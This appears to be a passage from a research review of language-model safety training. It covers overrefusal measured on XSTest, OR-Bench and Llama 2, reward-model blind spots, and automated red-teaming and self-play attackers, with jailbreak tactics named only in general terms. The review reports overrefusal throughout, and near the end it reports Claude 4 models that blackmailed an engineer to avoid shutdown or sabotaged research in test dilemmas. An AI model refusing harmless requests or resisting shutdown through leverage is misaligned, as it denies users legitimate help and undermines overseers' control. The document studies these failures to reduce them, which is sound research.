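XSTest remains a standard test of overrefusal. Its 250 hand-written prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones. In one example, a programmer asks how to "kill" a Python process. OKTest is similar. OR-Bench is synthetic and includes an especially difficult subset, OR-Bench-Hard.

Small open models can do very badly on these tests after safety training. Kim and Kim trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B that properly answered between 39% and 83% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and between 41% and 85% of those in OKTest. Xue and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had modified to refuse less. It refused 17% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts before their safety training and between 59% and nearly 100% afterwards, depending on which harmless examples they included in the training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues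 (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, tested existing defences against attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One defence cut the attackers' success rate to 5.46%, but the model then refused 75.96% of borderline prompts.

These figures come from models that researchers trained to study the problem. They show how severe overrefusal can become, but not how common it is in commercial products.

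### The causal claim and its rivals

For the shift in the data to cause overrefusal, four things would have to happen:

1. As the policy becomes safer, fewer comparisons set a safe answer against an unsafe one.
2. A reward model retrained on these comparisons overrates refusals of borderline prompts, or a cost model puts harmless answers on the unsafe side of zero.
3. Policy training makes those refusals more likely.
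4. In the next round, both answers to a borderline prompt are refusals, so the labels cannot show that a direct answer would have been better.

The second step is the weakest, because a shortage of unsafe answers may make the scoring model less accurate but does not determine the direction of the error. In the DPO experiment by Razin and colleagues, most of the training pairs consisted of two refusals, and training on them made the models refuse dangerous requests less often.

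There are also four rival explanations:

- The developers used too much safety data in proportion to everything else.
- The data contained no harmless borderline prompts, so the model never learned that an alarming word can appear in an innocent question.
- The model learned to refuse from surface cues, such as the word "kill", and not from the user's intent.
- The labelling rules rewarded refusal. If labellers only judge which answer is less harmful, a refusal is hard to beat.

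All four can operate in a single round. Some would also get worse over several rounds, because each round usually adds safety data and training steps. So a rise in overrefusal from one round to the next would not be enough to show that the shift in comparisons caused it.

### Therapy advice from Anthropic's early models

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. The policies might tell a user who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. This advice is safe, but it is little use for a minor complaint, such as a late train.

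The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness score had already reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness score was still within the range, probably because declining is easier to learn than helping.

The labelling rule contributed to the problem because crowdworkers chose the more harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid but not what a good response looked like. Early versions of the experiment used the opposite rule, but some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful answer.

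This case shows that training a policy to the limits of its safety data can produce stock, evasive answers. But safer answers from later rounds cannot have been the main cause, because nearly all the red-teaming comparisons came from the starting model. The data also had too few comparisons between good safe answers, while the argument about repeated rounds is that too many comparisons between safe answers cause overrefusal.

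Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in policy training, though traces of the behaviour remained. That remedy fits the explanation that training gave safety too much weight.

### More safety data in Llama 2

To test the effect of the amount of safety data, Meta's researchers trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness samples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples.

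False refusals increased with the amount of safety data. They rose from 0.006% (one case) to 0.05% (eight cases) on ordinary helpfulness prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the increase.

If the 15% rate belongs to the version with no safety data, adding safety data explains less than half of the final 27% refusal rate on borderline prompts. Some of the other refusals may have come from patterns in the helpfulness data, and the classifier that detected refusals may have made mistakes.

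One of the prompts was a question about what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The model trained with no safety data tried to answer but wrongly described a spicy Thai dish. The model trained with all the safety data warned the user against sexual activity with a pan. Meta's safety reward model scored the first answer 0.53 and the second 0.92. A reward model can therefore score an absurd refusal of a harmless question much higher than an attempt to answer it.

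This experiment varied the amount of safety data but not the round it came from. It supports the first rival explanation and means that any study of repeated rounds has to control for the growing amount of safety data.

### Overrefusal after a single stage of training

Several recent studies have produced overrefusal by training a model directly on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Most of them use no learned reward model that could become miscalibrated, and none needs repeated rounds of training.

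#### Harmless words that trigger refusals

Xue and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful prompts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training prompts, and they call what remains a refusal trigger. For example, a prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote the triggers in three steps, making them less similar to the originals each time.

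The table shows how often the modified Llama 3 8B refused these harmless prompts. In the last column, harmless instructions carried 80% of the weight in training.

| Harmless prompt | Before training | Trained on refusals alone | With harmless instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Some details removed | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
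| General restatement | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is not very informative, since a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. The last column is better evidence. The model refused harmless prompts more often when they were closer to the harmful ones it had trained on, even though most of the training weight was on harmless instructions. In a separate test on Llama 2, the ordinary questions the model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered.

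#### Why refusal spreads to borderline prompts

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked refusals during a single training run. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As training continued, refusals of harmful and borderline prompts rose together. The two larger models eventually resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of borderline ones. For part of its training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even to describe how a hurricane forms.

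Lu and colleagues explain this with an approximate rule for how training on one prompt affects another:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $x$ is the harmful prompt in the training data and $x'$ is some other prompt. $K$ measures how much a change in the model's parameters that affects its response to one also affects its response to the other. $K$ stayed high between harmful and borderline prompts throughout training, so each step that taught the model to refuse a harmful prompt also made it more likely to refuse a borderline one.

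Adding borderline prompts with correct answers may not fully prevent this. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, consider a borderline prompt with a helpful answer $y$ and a refusal $y'$. They measure the model's preference for refusing as

$$m = \log p(y' \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

If $\bar g$ is the average gradient from harmful prompts and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one training step on those prompts changes the preference by approximately

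$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g' - g,\; \bar g\rangle$$

where $g'$ is the gradient that would teach the model to refuse the borderline prompt, and $g$ is the one that would teach it to answer. The preference for refusing rises if $\bar g$ is more closely aligned with $g'$ than with $g$. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from different harmful prompts were also very similar to each other, so their effects added up.

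This explanation suggests that overrefusal should increase mostly in the early rounds. Once a model reliably refuses harmful prompts, further training on the same refusals produces only small gradients, so it should push the model less toward refusing borderline prompts. Later rounds would renew that push mainly when red-teamers found new kinds of harmful prompt. This prediction, which Chen and colleagues did not test, differs from the claim that overrefusal grows because the answers have become safe.

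#### Whether models can tell the prompts apart

A model might refuse borderline prompts because it cannot distinguish them from harmful ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three models, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones. The classifiers separated the two groups well, but when given 100 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, they tended to classify these as harmful too.

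The models may still have the relevant information. The classifiers were not trained on borderline prompts, so they may have learned to detect dangerous subjects rather than harmful intent. Chen and colleagues found that harmful and borderline prompts were visibly separate in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and overlapped more in later layers. The model may therefore represent a difference that has little influence on its final answer.

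#### How the wording of refusals matters

Kim and Kim changed only how the refusals were written. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. A typical safety answer opens with a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explains why. The researchers made versions that kept only the statement or only the explanation, and others in which the explanation named the specific action requested.

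The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, so a low figure in the last column is better.

| Safety answers in training | XSTest prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered | AdvBench requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Statement and explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% |
| Explanation naming the action | 80% | 72% | 4% |

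After training on both the stock statement and the explanation, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on explanations alone, it gave instructions for the balloon but still declined to help blow up a house. Moving the stock statement from the start of the answer to the end raised the XSTest figure from 39% to 60%. Opening with the stock statement seems to make the model more likely to react to alarming words.

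The improvement came with a small increase in compliance on another set of harmful requests, from 2% to 6% for the explanation-only model. The model's average result on four tests of resistance to attacks was about the same as before.

These results are relevant to pairs in which both answers are safe. If labellers prefer a specific explanation to a curt apology, comparisons between two refusals could teach the policy a style that causes less overrefusal. A preference for the apology could have the opposite effect. Kim and Kim used supervised training, so they did not test either possibility with a reward model.

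### Missing comparisons at OpenAI

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the case closest to the third premise. OpenAI's annotators collected four answers to each safety-related prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons, trained a reward model on them and trained a policy against that model. The policy got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

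The cause was that the comparisons included too few bad refusals. The researchers had asked annotators to collect varied answers, but had not said how often the answers to a harmless prompt should include a bad refusal. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones.

If a reward model's only input were whether an answer was a refusal, and refusals won three-quarters of their comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula would score refusals $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, higher than other answers. The real model also took the prompt as input, and its scores were less extreme, with refusals of harmless prompts scoring almost as high as helpful answers. That was enough to make the policy end up refusing everything, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

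The researchers filled the gap by replacing one of the poorer answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. A policy trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything. This is good evidence for the second and third steps of the causal claim, that missing comparisons can distort a reward model and cause overrefusal.

The gap came from the annotators' instructions, but later rounds could create one like it. If a policy refuses a harmless prompt with probability $q$ and its answers are independent, the share of answer pairs with one refusal and one direct answer is $2q(1-q)$, as with mixed pairs. This share is 42% when $q$ is 30%, but only about 4% if training lowers $q$ to 2% or raises it to 98%. The data then contains few comparisons in which a refusal loses to a direct answer, while red-teaming may keep supplying harmful prompts on which refusals win. A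 developer who trained only on the latest comparisons might then have the same imbalance that OpenAI had.

When the prompt is harmless, both answers in a preference pair are usually safe. The pairs that protect against overrefusal are therefore usually safe-safe pairs, but the overall share of safe-safe pairs is a poor indicator of overrefusal risk.

### Remedies that change what training rewards

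Most of the successful remedies for overrefusal change the prompts, the labels or the definition of a good answer, rather than how developers run repeated rounds of training. This suggests that the repeated rounds are not the main cause.

#### Harmless borderline prompts

Xue and colleagues found that the choice of harmless training examples affected overrefusal far more than their number. They turned their refusal triggers into 248 harmless examples with helpful answers and compared these with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The modified Llama 3 8B refused 99.9% of OR-Bench-Hard and 96% of a set of school maths problems when trained with the ordinary instructions, but 59% and 1% when trained with the 248 matched examples.

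The matched examples made the model slightly less safe. In one test, 8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 1% for the version trained on ordinary instructions, though the rate was 86% before any safety training. Overrefusal on OR-Bench-Hard also remained far above the original 17%. *FalseReject* (2025), which trains models on borderline prompts with structured reasoning, reports that its method maintained or improved resistance to every attack it tested.

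Chen and colleagues go further and change the gradients. Their method removes the part of each borderline prompt's gradient that lies along the main directions for refusing harmful prompts. It also trains the model to represent borderline and harmful prompts differently. Compared with the next-best method, it improved overrefusal results by up to 14% in relative terms and slightly improved safety.

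#### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem of missing comparisons by adding explicit rules to the reward. A language model checks each answer against simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is mostly the estimated probability that statement $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights on synthetic answers so that the total reward would rank good answers above bad ones. If the policy refuses a harmless prompt during training, the rules penalise that refusal directly, even if no labeller has ever compared one.

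Human evaluators who knew the policy well then judged three large models:

| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Corrected human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed most of the overrefusal that the human data had caused, but they let through a little more unsafe content. Overrefusal also varied by test. The model trained on human data refused about 15% of the harmless prompts in this evaluation, but only 4.5% of those in XSTest.

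When smaller models judged responses using the rules, safety stayed about the same but the policy refused more harmless prompts. A larger share of prompts that called for refusal made the policy safer but also more likely to overrefuse.

#### Safe completions

Safe completions, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, change the model's training objective. Earlier training taught the model to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse, which made it sensitive to phrasing. Yuan and colleagues give two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

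Safe-completion training applies the safety rules to the model's answer instead. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for being as helpful as those rules allow. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

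Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment, using models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other model on benign and malicious requests, and safer when the user's intent was unclear. In a separate human evaluation of 2,000 prompts, reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model.

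Changing the training target can therefore make a model more helpful without reducing safety training. But these results overstate the effect on overrefusal. Helpfulness rose by more than one point out of four on malicious requests, but that gain came from better refusals, since a full answer would have been wrong. On benign requests, where overrefusal occurs, the gain was significant but small.

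### Overrefusal from round to round

No study seems to have tracked overrefusal by round while keeping the mix and amount of data fixed. Lu and colleagues measured it over time, but only within one training run. *SafeEvo* (2026) also follows a single run. It finds that the parts of Llama-3-8B that produce refusals change gradually, but it does not measure overrefusal from round to round.

The five-round medical project by Nghiem and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the shift causes overrefusal. In five of its six runs, overrefusal was higher after the fifth round than after the first, though in one of those five it was only one percentage point higher. But the researchers had kept the two answers in each DPO pair different, so a loss of contrast is unlikely to explain the increases. Additional training and biased judges are more plausible causes.

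Old data can also cause overrefusal over several rounds. Mu and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model based on outdated safety data, and the policy refused many harmless prompts. Adding the rules reduced overrefusal by 10% and made the policy safer. Developers who keep old comparisons for their examples of harm may therefore also preserve an older, stricter standard, unless they relabel the comparisons.

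A direct test would train two policies for several rounds with the same prompts and equal numbers of comparisons and updates. One would learn from fresh comparisons of its own latest answers, and the other from additional comparisons of the starting model's answers. After each round, researchers would measure overrefusal and check how highly each reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts. If the shift causes overrefusal, the policy trained on fresh comparisons should refuse more harmless prompts than the other, and its reward model should score those refusals higher over successive rounds. If overrefusal rose equally in both policies, the amount of safety training would be the likelier cause.

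## Harmful behaviour that later rounds stop labelling

A policy that refuses too many harmless requests can still help with harmful ones. According to the fourth premise, repeated rounds leave such gaps because the labels stop covering kinds of harm that the reward or cost model misjudges. These models do misjudge some harms, and labelling a safer policy's ordinary answers is a poor way to find them. But developers who search for failures in every round have usually made their models harder to misuse. No one has yet tested whether a retrained reward model forgets harms that are no longer in the labels.

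### How blind spots arise

A blind spot arises only when the scoring model makes an error that the current labels don't cover. If the labels cover the error, retraining can correct it.

Sometimes harmful behaviour goes unlabelled because it was never sampled. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the harmlessness training was chat without tools. In later tests with fictional dilemmas, where the models acted autonomously as agents, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to the missing training data. They also believe that the preference model of the time was "not well calibrated" on how to behave in this setting, so it probably had the same gap as the policy.

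In other cases, labellers covered a harm once, and its share of the data shrank as later rounds added other pairs. Han and colleagues put the most urgent categories of harm into their early rounds. If questions about poison supplied 500 of the 6,250 pairs in a first round and none after that, they would make up 8% of that round's data but under 3% of the pooled data after three rounds of that size.

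Labellers can also miss a harm because the answer looks safe. A parent might ask how much of a painkiller to give a toddler and get a warm, careful-sounding reply that recommends a dose meant for a much older child. A labeller with no medical training would probably mark it safe, and more labels from similar people would reinforce the mistake.

Of these causes, only dilution follows directly from the shift in the data. The gap in Claude 4's training could have arisen in a single round. Labellers catch the obvious failures first, so repeated rounds might make convincing but harmful answers more common among the failures that remain.

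### Why an absence of harm in the data proves little

In safety training, the policy determines which answers labellers see. Once it refuses direct questions about poison, labellers stop seeing recipes for poison, and the new labels can't be used to check whether the reward model would still give one a low score. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in lending, where a bank finds out whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them, so its records contain little evidence about the applicants it turned down.

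If the reward model starts to overrate those recipes and training brings them back, fresh samples can expose the error, but only if developers sample at least some of the prompts that now produce the recipes.

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 elicits a certain harm, and a developer samples 5,000 prompts at random. The chance of missing the harm entirely is

$$(1-0.0001)^{5000} \approx 0.61$$

or about 61%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 prompts. Meanwhile, a service that handled ten million similar prompts a day would give about 1,000 harmful answers daily. A clean sample of 5,000 can rule out only rates above about 6 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if the developer found one example, a single pair among thousands would teach the reward model little.

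Later rounds are less likely to label harmful behaviour that a prompt elicits only occasionally, because even when the developer samples that prompt, both answers in the pair will usually be safe.

The loss of diversity that Bai and colleagues describe makes rare answers even harder to find. They ran into this when measuring gender bias by having models complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". After RLHF, the models were more than ten times less likely to use a gendered word, so the results would have been mostly noise. When the researchers reworded the test to bring gendered words back, the large models showed biases very similar to those of the original language models, which the first test would have missed.

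Developers can at least look for prompts unlike those in their data. Bai and colleagues built a detector using only helpfulness prompts. It measured how far a model's internal representation of a new prompt was from its representations of those prompts. Given one harmful prompt and one ordinary one, the best version rated the harmful one as more unusual about 85% of the time. Giving the detector ten examples of harmful prompts raised this to 94%. Such a detector can flag unfamiliar prompts, but it can't tell whether the reward model scores them wrongly.

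### What human red-teamers found

Red-teaming improves the odds of finding a failure. If red-teamers' prompts trigger the failure once in 100 tries, about 300 prompts give a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

An early large study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. Workers first attacked a model that had only been prompted to behave well. The researchers trained a preference model on the resulting comparisons, used it to train RLHF policies, and had workers attack those too. Across sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, larger RLHF policies were harder to attack, while larger plain and prompted models were not.

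Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, but they often avoided harm by being evasive. A low rate of successful attacks can therefore reflect overrefusal as well as better judgement.

About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflected what a small group thought to try. Ganguli and colleagues also did not know what expertise their workers had, and the workers could easily have missed a mistake like the one in the toddler's dose.

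### Automated attackers over several rounds

Developers now train language models to do much of this searching. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds of training an attacker model against a defender model that already resisted most known attacks at the start. They gave the attacker strategies from ten research papers and trained it on its successful attacks, then trained the defender to refuse the prompts that had worked.

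To measure progress, the researchers gave the attacker 100 new harmful requests and eight attempts at each, and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. The average for known attacks below covers six methods.

| Successful attacks | Original defender | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained attacker, before adapting to this defender | 55% | 4% | 7% |
| Trained attacker, after adapting | 73% | 9% | not tested |
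| Known attacks | 12.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| An attack missing from the training material | 100% | 96% | 38% |

The defender improved greatly, even though the attacker had not become weaker. The attacker's success rate against another well-defended model, which never trained on these attacks, rose from 39% to 57% and then 60%.

The last row shows that a model can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to a new one. After the first round, known attacks almost never worked, but an unfamiliar one still succeeded 96% of the time. That figure comes from a strict rule-based check. A language model judge rated the original defender as having resisted most of these attacks, so the percentages may overstate the harm. The second round reduced the weakness, even though the training material did not include that attack.

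*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the original defender. The attacker started with no example attacks and had to discover its own. The researchers tested the defender on five other attack methods, using a score that takes into account how specific and convincing any harmful answers are. The average score fell by 43.2% after one round and by 76.0% after three, and each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

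In a control experiment, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the defender on attacks from a single existing method, and the average score fell by only 28.6%. The defender improved sharply against that method but much less against attacks that worked differently.

Closing these gaps also caused overrefusal. The attacker had often used fiction and role-play, so the defender became more likely to refuse prompts that used them. After one round, the defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 8% of those with a safe context such as a game or story. Training on one kind of data can make a policy refuse too many prompts of one style while leaving it open to other attacks.

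The defender also showed a possible sign of forgetting. On one benchmark, its refusal rate for harmful requests translated into less widely used languages fell from 92% to 77%. The evidence is weak, because the rate rose from 54% to 69% on another benchmark and most of the harmful answers contained little usable detail.

Forgetting can be avoided. The method in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) keeps lessons about attacks in a memory outside the model. After the researchers added lessons from new kinds of attack, their guard models stopped all the new attacks tested and did no worse against the earlier ones. Lessons stored in the model's weights may not be kept as reliably.

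### Whether the attacks narrow too

An automated attacker is also a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so its prompts can lose diversity just as a defender's answers do. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, even though the starting requests varied. When they used self-play, in which one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

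The likely reason is that an attacker with one reliable way past a fixed defender gains nothing by looking for another. If the defender learns to block that tactic, the attacker has to change. Tactics changed in this way between the two rounds that Wang and colleagues ran. Fiction and role-play fell from about a quarter of successful attacks in the first round to under 5% in the second, when abstract technical language and indirect questions became the most common tactics.

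A changing defender may not be enough to keep attacks varied. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play at OpenAI on the scale of the company's large reinforcement learning runs. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses restored the variety, because the attacker had to find what worked on each one.

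Attackers trained this way mostly kept their old skills. Wallace and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training, and the later attackers were better at breaking nearly all the defenders. Developers can also keep the attackers themselves. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains two models against each other, recommends reusing the attacker for stress tests. Running a first-round attacker against a third-round policy would show whether an old weakness had returned.

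The search can also stall if the defender becomes too strong, because an attacker that always fails has no successes to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses this by training the attacker on its own first, so that the defender does not dominate once they train together.

#### What self-play does for the defender

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. Before this training, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 74% of the adversarial prompts in one benchmark. Training on fixed attacks cut this to 51%, and self-play cut it to 37%. Both trained models still answered more than 96% of the harmless XSTest prompts. In self-play, the attacker earned rewards for provoking refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers.

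OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red and its precursors to train several generations of models. Most of these attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a message, web page or file to hijack a model. In a test based on an outside competition, the success rate of GPT-Red's attacks fell with each generation from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The models also differed in other ways, so training on the attacks may not account for the whole improvement.

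GPT-5.6 resisted only between just over 50% and 89% of attacks when tested on attacks, datasets and a whole field of tasks that the researchers had kept out of training. GPT-Red has also had less training on requests for harmful content, the kind of attack most relevant to safety comparisons.

#### Gaps in the judge

Liu and colleagues prove that self-play could, in principle, remove every unsafe answer. An attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, a defender $\pi_D$ gives an answer $y_D$, and a judge scores the result:

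$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

Safe answers score zero or more, and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing its behaviour, no prompt can lead to a score below zero. If one did, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by refusing it.

But "safe" here means safe according to the judge $r$. If the judge labels the wrong dose for a toddler as safe, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets none for avoiding it. Self-play can therefore find only the policy failures that the judge recognises as harmful. When Liu and colleagues trained with one judge and tested with another, safety still improved, so the gains were not specific to one judge, though both judges could still miss the same harms.

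This also limits what these experiments can show about the fourth premise. Wang et al. and Liu et al. used judges that did not change between rounds, but a scoring model retrained on increasingly safe comparisons might lose information that a fixed judge keeps. Some of the OpenAI tasks avoid this problem by using a program to check the outcome, such as whether the model revealed a secret number, but no simple program can check whether medical advice is harmful.

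### How far safety training carries over

No developer can label every kind of harm, so safety depends on training in one situation carrying over to others. Kutasov and colleagues found that it sometimes generalised narrowly and sometimes broadly when they tried to fix the behaviour behind the blackmail. In most of their experiments, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 further. The table shows how often versions of Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

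| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model acting well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved results on the test but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

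The advice data generalised much more widely. In those conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet training on them worked as well on the test as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. It also gave the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

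In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training also produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

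The policy therefore doesn't necessarily behave badly when it meets a kind of harm that has disappeared from the labels or never appeared in them. This is the best evidence against the fourth premise, but it concerns only the policy's behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues did not report whether the preference model's judgement also improved. They also warn that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that Claude might still take harmful actions in untested situations.

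## Choosing which answers to compare and label

Developers can sample many answers from a policy, choose which two are worth comparing, and label only those. This approach, a form of active learning, can restore contrasts that disappear as a policy gets safer. But the chosen pairs no longer represent the policy's ordinary answers, which can skew the scoring model and mislead anyone who uses the pairs to measure progress. It is also uncertain how much the approach reduces labeling. Some experiments needed a tenth or a sixth as many labels as random sampling, but the most direct test on harmlessness data showed almost no benefit.

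### Rules for choosing pairs

Most rules need an estimate of what the reward model does not yet know. Developers can get one by training several reward models, or several small output networks on top of one model, from different random starting points. Let $p_k$ be model $k$'s probability that a labeller prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over $K$ models. The entropy $H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ measures how uncertain a prediction is, and peaks at 0.69 when $p$ is 50%. Three common rules score a pair as follows:

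$$\text{predictive uncertainty} = H(\bar p)$$

$$\text{disagreement} = \operatorname{Var}_k(p_k)$$

$$\text{expected information gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

The table applies them to three pairs of answers about the mother's bank account, with invented predictions.

| Pair | Chance of preferring the first answer | Predictive uncertainty | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
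| Two similar refusals | All models: 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| A refusal and a crime-novel scene with the same steps | Half: 95%, half: 5% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| A refusal and direct instructions for fraud | All models: 95% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same predictive uncertainty, but for different reasons. The models give the two refusals even odds because labellers are split between them. The models disagree about the novel scene, and their predictions average 50% because half of them are badly wrong. A few labels would show which half.

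Suppose a developer collects 100 labels on pairs like the two refusals, and they split evenly. The developer now knows the true rate to within about five percentage points, but predictive uncertainty is still 0.69. A developer who chose pairs by predictive uncertainty could therefore keep buying labels on near-ties between two safe answers indefinitely. Expected information gain avoids this by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual models, which more labels cannot remove. If labellers are split because nobody has told them what makes a good refusal, a clearer guideline will help more than extra labels.

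Disagreement and information gain can still miss a mistake that all the models share. If every model gives a high score to the warm reply with the wrong painkiller dose, both measures are zero.

Optimal design scores a whole batch of comparisons together. In the version called D-optimality, which Shen and colleagues adapted to reward models, developers choose the batch $\mathcal{C}$ that maximises the determinant of the Fisher information:

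$$\det \sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{C}} \hat p(1-\hat p)\,(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)^{\top}$$

In the earlier example with two features, harm and hedging, this determinant is proportional to the number of mixed pairs multiplied by the number of safe-safe pairs. An even split scores highest, a batch with 5% mixed pairs scores 19% as much, and a batch of only one kind scores zero. D-optimality would therefore correct a shortage of mixed pairs. A "past-aware" version also counts information from earlier rounds, so a developer who already had 500 mixed pairs and could collect 500 more labels would do best to use them all on safe-safe pairs.

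A simpler rule is to choose the pair with the largest predicted gap, $|r(x,A)-r(x,B)|$. In the table, that pair is the refusal and the direct instructions. Gap rules have done well in several experiments with DPO, even though labelling this pair looks wasteful because every model already predicts the outcome.

### The first experiments with language models

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) tested the gap rule using DPO's implicit score. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks confidently but wrongly, and many pairs with large predicted gaps are of this kind. They trained one model of about 800 million parameters to write positive film reviews and another to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs, and they ran each configuration nine times.

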